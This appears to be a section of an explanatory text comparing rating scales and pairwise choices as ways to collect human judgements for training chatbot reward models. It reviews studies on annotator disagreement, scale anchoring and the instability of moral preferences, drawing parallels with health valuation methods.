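Companies that train chatbots face much the same choice as health economists, because they also have to turn people's opinions into numbers. The language model behind a chatbot can write many answers to one prompt. Developers pay annotators to judge some of these answers, usually by rating each one on a scale or by choosing the better of two. The developers then train a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of an answer, and use its scores to guide the chatbot.

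### How judgements become a reward model

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, give a training formula for each kind of judgement. Let x be the prompt and y an answer. For ratings, they convert each mark from 1 to 7 into a number a between 0 and 1, then adjust the reward model f to minimise the average of

(σ(f(x, y)) − a)².

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the seven marks are evenly spaced, a rating of 5 becomes 0.67. A model that predicts 0.50 for that answer has a squared error of 0.17² ≈ 0.03.

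For choices, let y₁ be the answer the annotator chose and y₂ the one she rejected. Training adjusts the reward model g to minimise the average of

−log σ(g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)).

The σ term is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, as in the joint model of TTO answers and paired choices. If the model scores two answers at 2 and 1, it predicts that 73% of people will choose the first. The penalty is 0.31 if an annotator chooses the first and 1.31 if she chooses the second. This formula can't use ties, so Bansal and colleagues discarded them.

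Because only the difference between scores matters, 102 and 101 would fit the choices as well as 2 and 1, so the scores can't show whether either answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises checking how well a reward model predicts new choices rather than treating its raw score as an absolute value. The scores also can't be compared across prompts, because adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the differences the formula uses. These limits don't matter if the developer only wants the best of several answers to one prompt, but they do if the chatbot should decline to answer when none is good enough.

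Ratings indicate how good an answer is, but they depend on how each annotator uses the scale. Suppose Ruth gives a decent answer 6 and another annotator gives it 4, although they would rank any set of answers the same way. If Ruth rates mostly cooking answers and the other annotator rates mostly medical ones, the reward model will learn to score cooking answers higher, even if the medical ones are just as good. The range and rank effects found in health ratings could distort these ratings further.

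Pairwise comparisons and rating scales both have trouble with items of similar quality. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that annotators forced to choose between two similar items break the tie arbitrarily, and that borderline items get noisy ratings on a scale. Yes-or-no checklists have achieved about 89% agreement, but they give coarser scores.

### How often ratings and choices disagree

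Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and choices for 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They converted the ratings into preferences and compared them with the choices. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of rating-based preference and choice.

| | Choice: first answer | Choice: second answer | Choice: equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
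| Ratings favour the first | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Ratings favour the second | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Ratings equal | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 |

The methods disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. In 45.0% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner, which needn't be a conflict because someone can give two answers a 6 and still prefer one. Ties were also likely because about 80% of answers scored above 4. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of those where both picked a winner, compared with the half expected by chance.

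The ratings and the choices also came from different people, 13 annotators for each, so some of the disagreement is between people. Annotators often disagreed even when they used the same method. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, the two matched only 62.7% of the time.

That figure includes half credit for cases where one side says "equal" and the other picks a winner, whereas the 59.4% includes all such cases as disagreements. With half credit, agreement between ratings and choices is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, almost the same as agreement between people making choices. However, the 63.1% comes from comparing two panels of three, which should agree more than a panel and a single person. The difference in method may therefore cause some of the disagreement, but these data don't show that it causes most of it.

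GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, judged 42,000 pairs both ways. Its ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs, though only 8.9% were outright reversals. Differences between people can't explain this disagreement. Ties again account for most of it, partly because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the answers.

Annotators' explanations suggest that they looked for different things when rating answers than when choosing between them. In one case, choosers preferred a dense answer and found the other dull, while raters marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes a case in which raters favoured density and choosers favoured accuracy, so the examples don't establish a general rule.

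### Testing a system with the method that trained it

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

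When people judged by choosing, Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% when the ratings model selected them, and 45.1% when the choice model did. When people judged by rating, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the choice model by 4.3. Each way of judging favoured the model trained with it, but the ratings model's lead of 0.7 points is about four of the 553 prompts and could easily be chance. It is more certain that the choice model's clear advantage disappeared when people gave ratings.

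A simple explanation is that each method leads judges to favour certain qualities, and the reward model learns to favour them too. If choosing between answers makes people favour vivid ones, a reward model trained on those choices will select vivid answers, and new judges who are also asked to choose will prefer them. Respondents in health studies likewise gave different weights to the same attributes when choosing and when matching. The training formula is probably not the cause, because the pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training.

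Developers should therefore test a system with at least one method they didn't use to train it. If the system scores better under both methods, the improvement is more likely to be real. If it scores better only under the training method, they have to decide which method is closer to how people will use the system.

### Why choices give a better order

Suppose everyone agrees on the order of a set of items, but each person can only give an item a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and approves of anything above a private threshold. The ratings distinguish two items only if somebody's threshold lies between them, and nobody knows the thresholds in advance. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) prove in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* that, under these conditions, the number of people needed for a nearly perfect ranking of n items grows in proportion to n². With comparisons, the number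 of questions grows in proportion to n log n. Going from 100 to 1,000 items therefore multiplies the number of people by 100 and the number of questions by 15.

The theorem assumes that people make no mistakes. This favours comparisons over ratings, because coarse ratings fail to separate items that are close, and people are least reliable when comparing those items. The theorem also covers only the order of the items, not their level.

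In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same judges use both methods. They say Bansal's annotators also did both tasks, but Bansal's appendix contradicts this. In their own study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in each category.

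| | Choices | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on order (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total expert time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

For the second row, the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs. The experts had studied reference paintings for each level of the scale before they began rating, yet their average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. They therefore still used the scale differently, even after more training than most annotators receive.

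The experts' choices were clearly more consistent than their ratings, but the ratings always came first, so the experts knew the paintings better by the time they chose. Choices also took about 15 times as long. One expert's choices correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices, while three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. Those three experts' ratings would take, in total, about a fifth of the time one expert needed for the choices. These correlations favour larger subgroups because the full panel includes their members, but they suggest that a team with a fixed budget should consider hiring more raters.

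### Combining ratings with choices

Experts compared paintings only within a category, so their choices couldn't show whether a good landscape was better than a good figure painting. Zhao and colleagues used ratings to supply the missing level. For each category and quality, they picked between three and six paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, and used these as anchors. They worked out the order from the choices with Elo, a scoring system from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison. After each pass through the data, they pulled the anchor paintings back towards their rated levels. They then converted each score q to the five-point scale with

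1 + 4 · σ(aq + b),

choosing a and b to fit the anchors.

A second statistical method gave final scores that differed from these by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 when neither method used anchors. But both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the anchors are at the right level. If experts in one category are stricter than those in another, the anchors will pass that difference on to every score. Health researchers face the same problem when they use TTO answers to anchor paired choices, since an error in the TTO answers shifts the whole scale.

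Other researchers collect more information with each choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes training a reward model on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. It compares several signs of strength, including whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight and how long she took to choose. Response time worked poorly, possibly because annotators were also writing explanations. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators choose between two responses, mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or leaves out something the task needs, and explain their reasons. The yes-or-no marks can show that both responses leak, which a choice between them can't.

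Slight preferences may be too unstable to use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They were so inconsistent about which response was "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". This makes the test more reliable but leaves out the close decisions, where models are most likely to differ.

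*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how robots should act around people, handles inconsistency by giving steadier annotators more weight. Each annotator judges the same 20 scenes twice, and their weight is the share of judgements that stay the same. Like inverse-variance pooling in health studies, this favours consistency whether or not the answers are right, so someone who approves of every action would get the highest possible weight.

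### Moral judgements that change from day to day

Instability is a greater concern when developers ask annotators about right and wrong, because people may have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports systematic inconsistencies in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. It looks for similar items that the same annotator scored at least 15 points apart. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the items, so repeating exactly the same question would be a cleaner test.

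Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with choices about who should receive a kidney. In each session, online participants read about 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, and chose which patient in each pair should have the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers changed the order of the patients and their features so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

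In the second study, people departed from their usual answer no more than 1% of the time when the right choice seemed obvious, and 12–14% of the time in the three controversial cases. The paper's summary gives a range of 10–18% across both studies. Two sessions would disagree more often than these figures suggest, because someone who departs from her usual answer at random 13% of the time will contradict herself in 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of pairs of sessions. In an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, 8–20% of participants changed their answers.

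People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones, so haste doesn't explain the changes. Their answers were least stable when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choices for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. Models fitted to data from a perfectly consistent rule did so for only 89%, so more than half the disagreement may come from the fitting.

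Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* A shorter version of the same study appeared in the AAAI-26 proceedings. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. They changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so less often when nearly all the features favoured one patient.

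Some people came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Others kept shifting the weight they gave to each feature. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with the least stable answers and models than for the 147 with the most stable. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because nobody can predict random answers. For the least stable group, the error rate also tended to rise with time since training.

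A developer then has to decide which answer to follow. If someone has thought further and changed her mind, the latest answer is the best guide, but if she is tired, an earlier one may be better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers also need people's reasons. Their results also count against giving consistent annotators more weight. People who took more features into account gave less stable answers, so weighting by consistency could favour those who apply a simple rule.

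These studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients over days or weeks. Doctors who make such decisions might answer more consistently, and people's views may change more over several years.

### Asking people for their values and reasons

Developers can ask people what a good answer should take into account, rather than which answer they prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious prompts, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, and told a chatbot what an AI system should consider when replying.

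If someone answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, or what the person had paid attention to when making a similar choice. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things the person attends to because they matter in themselves. One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience.

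Participants then read stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. Armstrong's procedure for combining preferences needs a numerical weight for each preference, but here people only judge which of two values is wiser.

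The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants produced a values card. 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if other people didn't judge their value the wisest. In one example, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose to the top as more people took part, although nobody had labelled her an expert.

Participants may feel well represented without having given a stable or accurate account of their values. The language model GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories, and the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. People may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A direct test would show half the participants a story that moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other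 one. If most people approved of whichever story they saw, the arrows would reflect the writing more than the values.

They also report that participants endorsed values from other prompts as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2%), and take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish one situation from another. They leave the method for training a model on the graph to later work. Until someone trains one system on a moral graph and another on choices from the same people, we can't tell which produces better answers.

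### What carries over from health valuation

The need for an anchor carries over to AI training because it follows from the mathematics of paired choices. Health researchers usually anchor their scale at being dead, but chatbot answers have no obvious equivalent. In practice, developers can instead ask annotators which answers are good enough to send, and set zero at the boundary. They can also have every annotator rate the same few reference answers and use those ratings to rescale the rest, as health researchers do with ratings of dead and full health. This doesn't remove every difference in how people use the scale.

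Time trade-off has no clear counterpart in this setting. An annotator could say how long she would wait for the better of two answers, but that mostly measures convenience, and it makes little sense for an answer that is dangerous or dishonest. Health valuation also offers little guidance on what happens when a system searches for high scores. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers favours those that the reward model overrates, so a small bias in the judgements can affect the chatbot more than it would affect an average health value.

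None of the AI studies described here tested for context effects the way Bleichrodt and Johannesson did. A developer could easily do so by having one group rate an answer among mostly poor ones and another group rate the same answer among mostly good ones. If the two groups' ratings differ, ratings collected in different batches aren't comparable.

These studies also didn't show annotators their own conflicting judgements and ask them to decide. Annotation websites are well suited to this because they already store every judgement. Suppose an annotator gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, then chooses B over A a week later. The website could show her both judgements and offer her the same options Ruth had. Researchers could then train one reward model on the original judgements and another on the revised ones, and compare how well each predicts the same annotators' later choices. As in the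 health studies, they would also need a comparison group that repeats the task without seeing the conflict.
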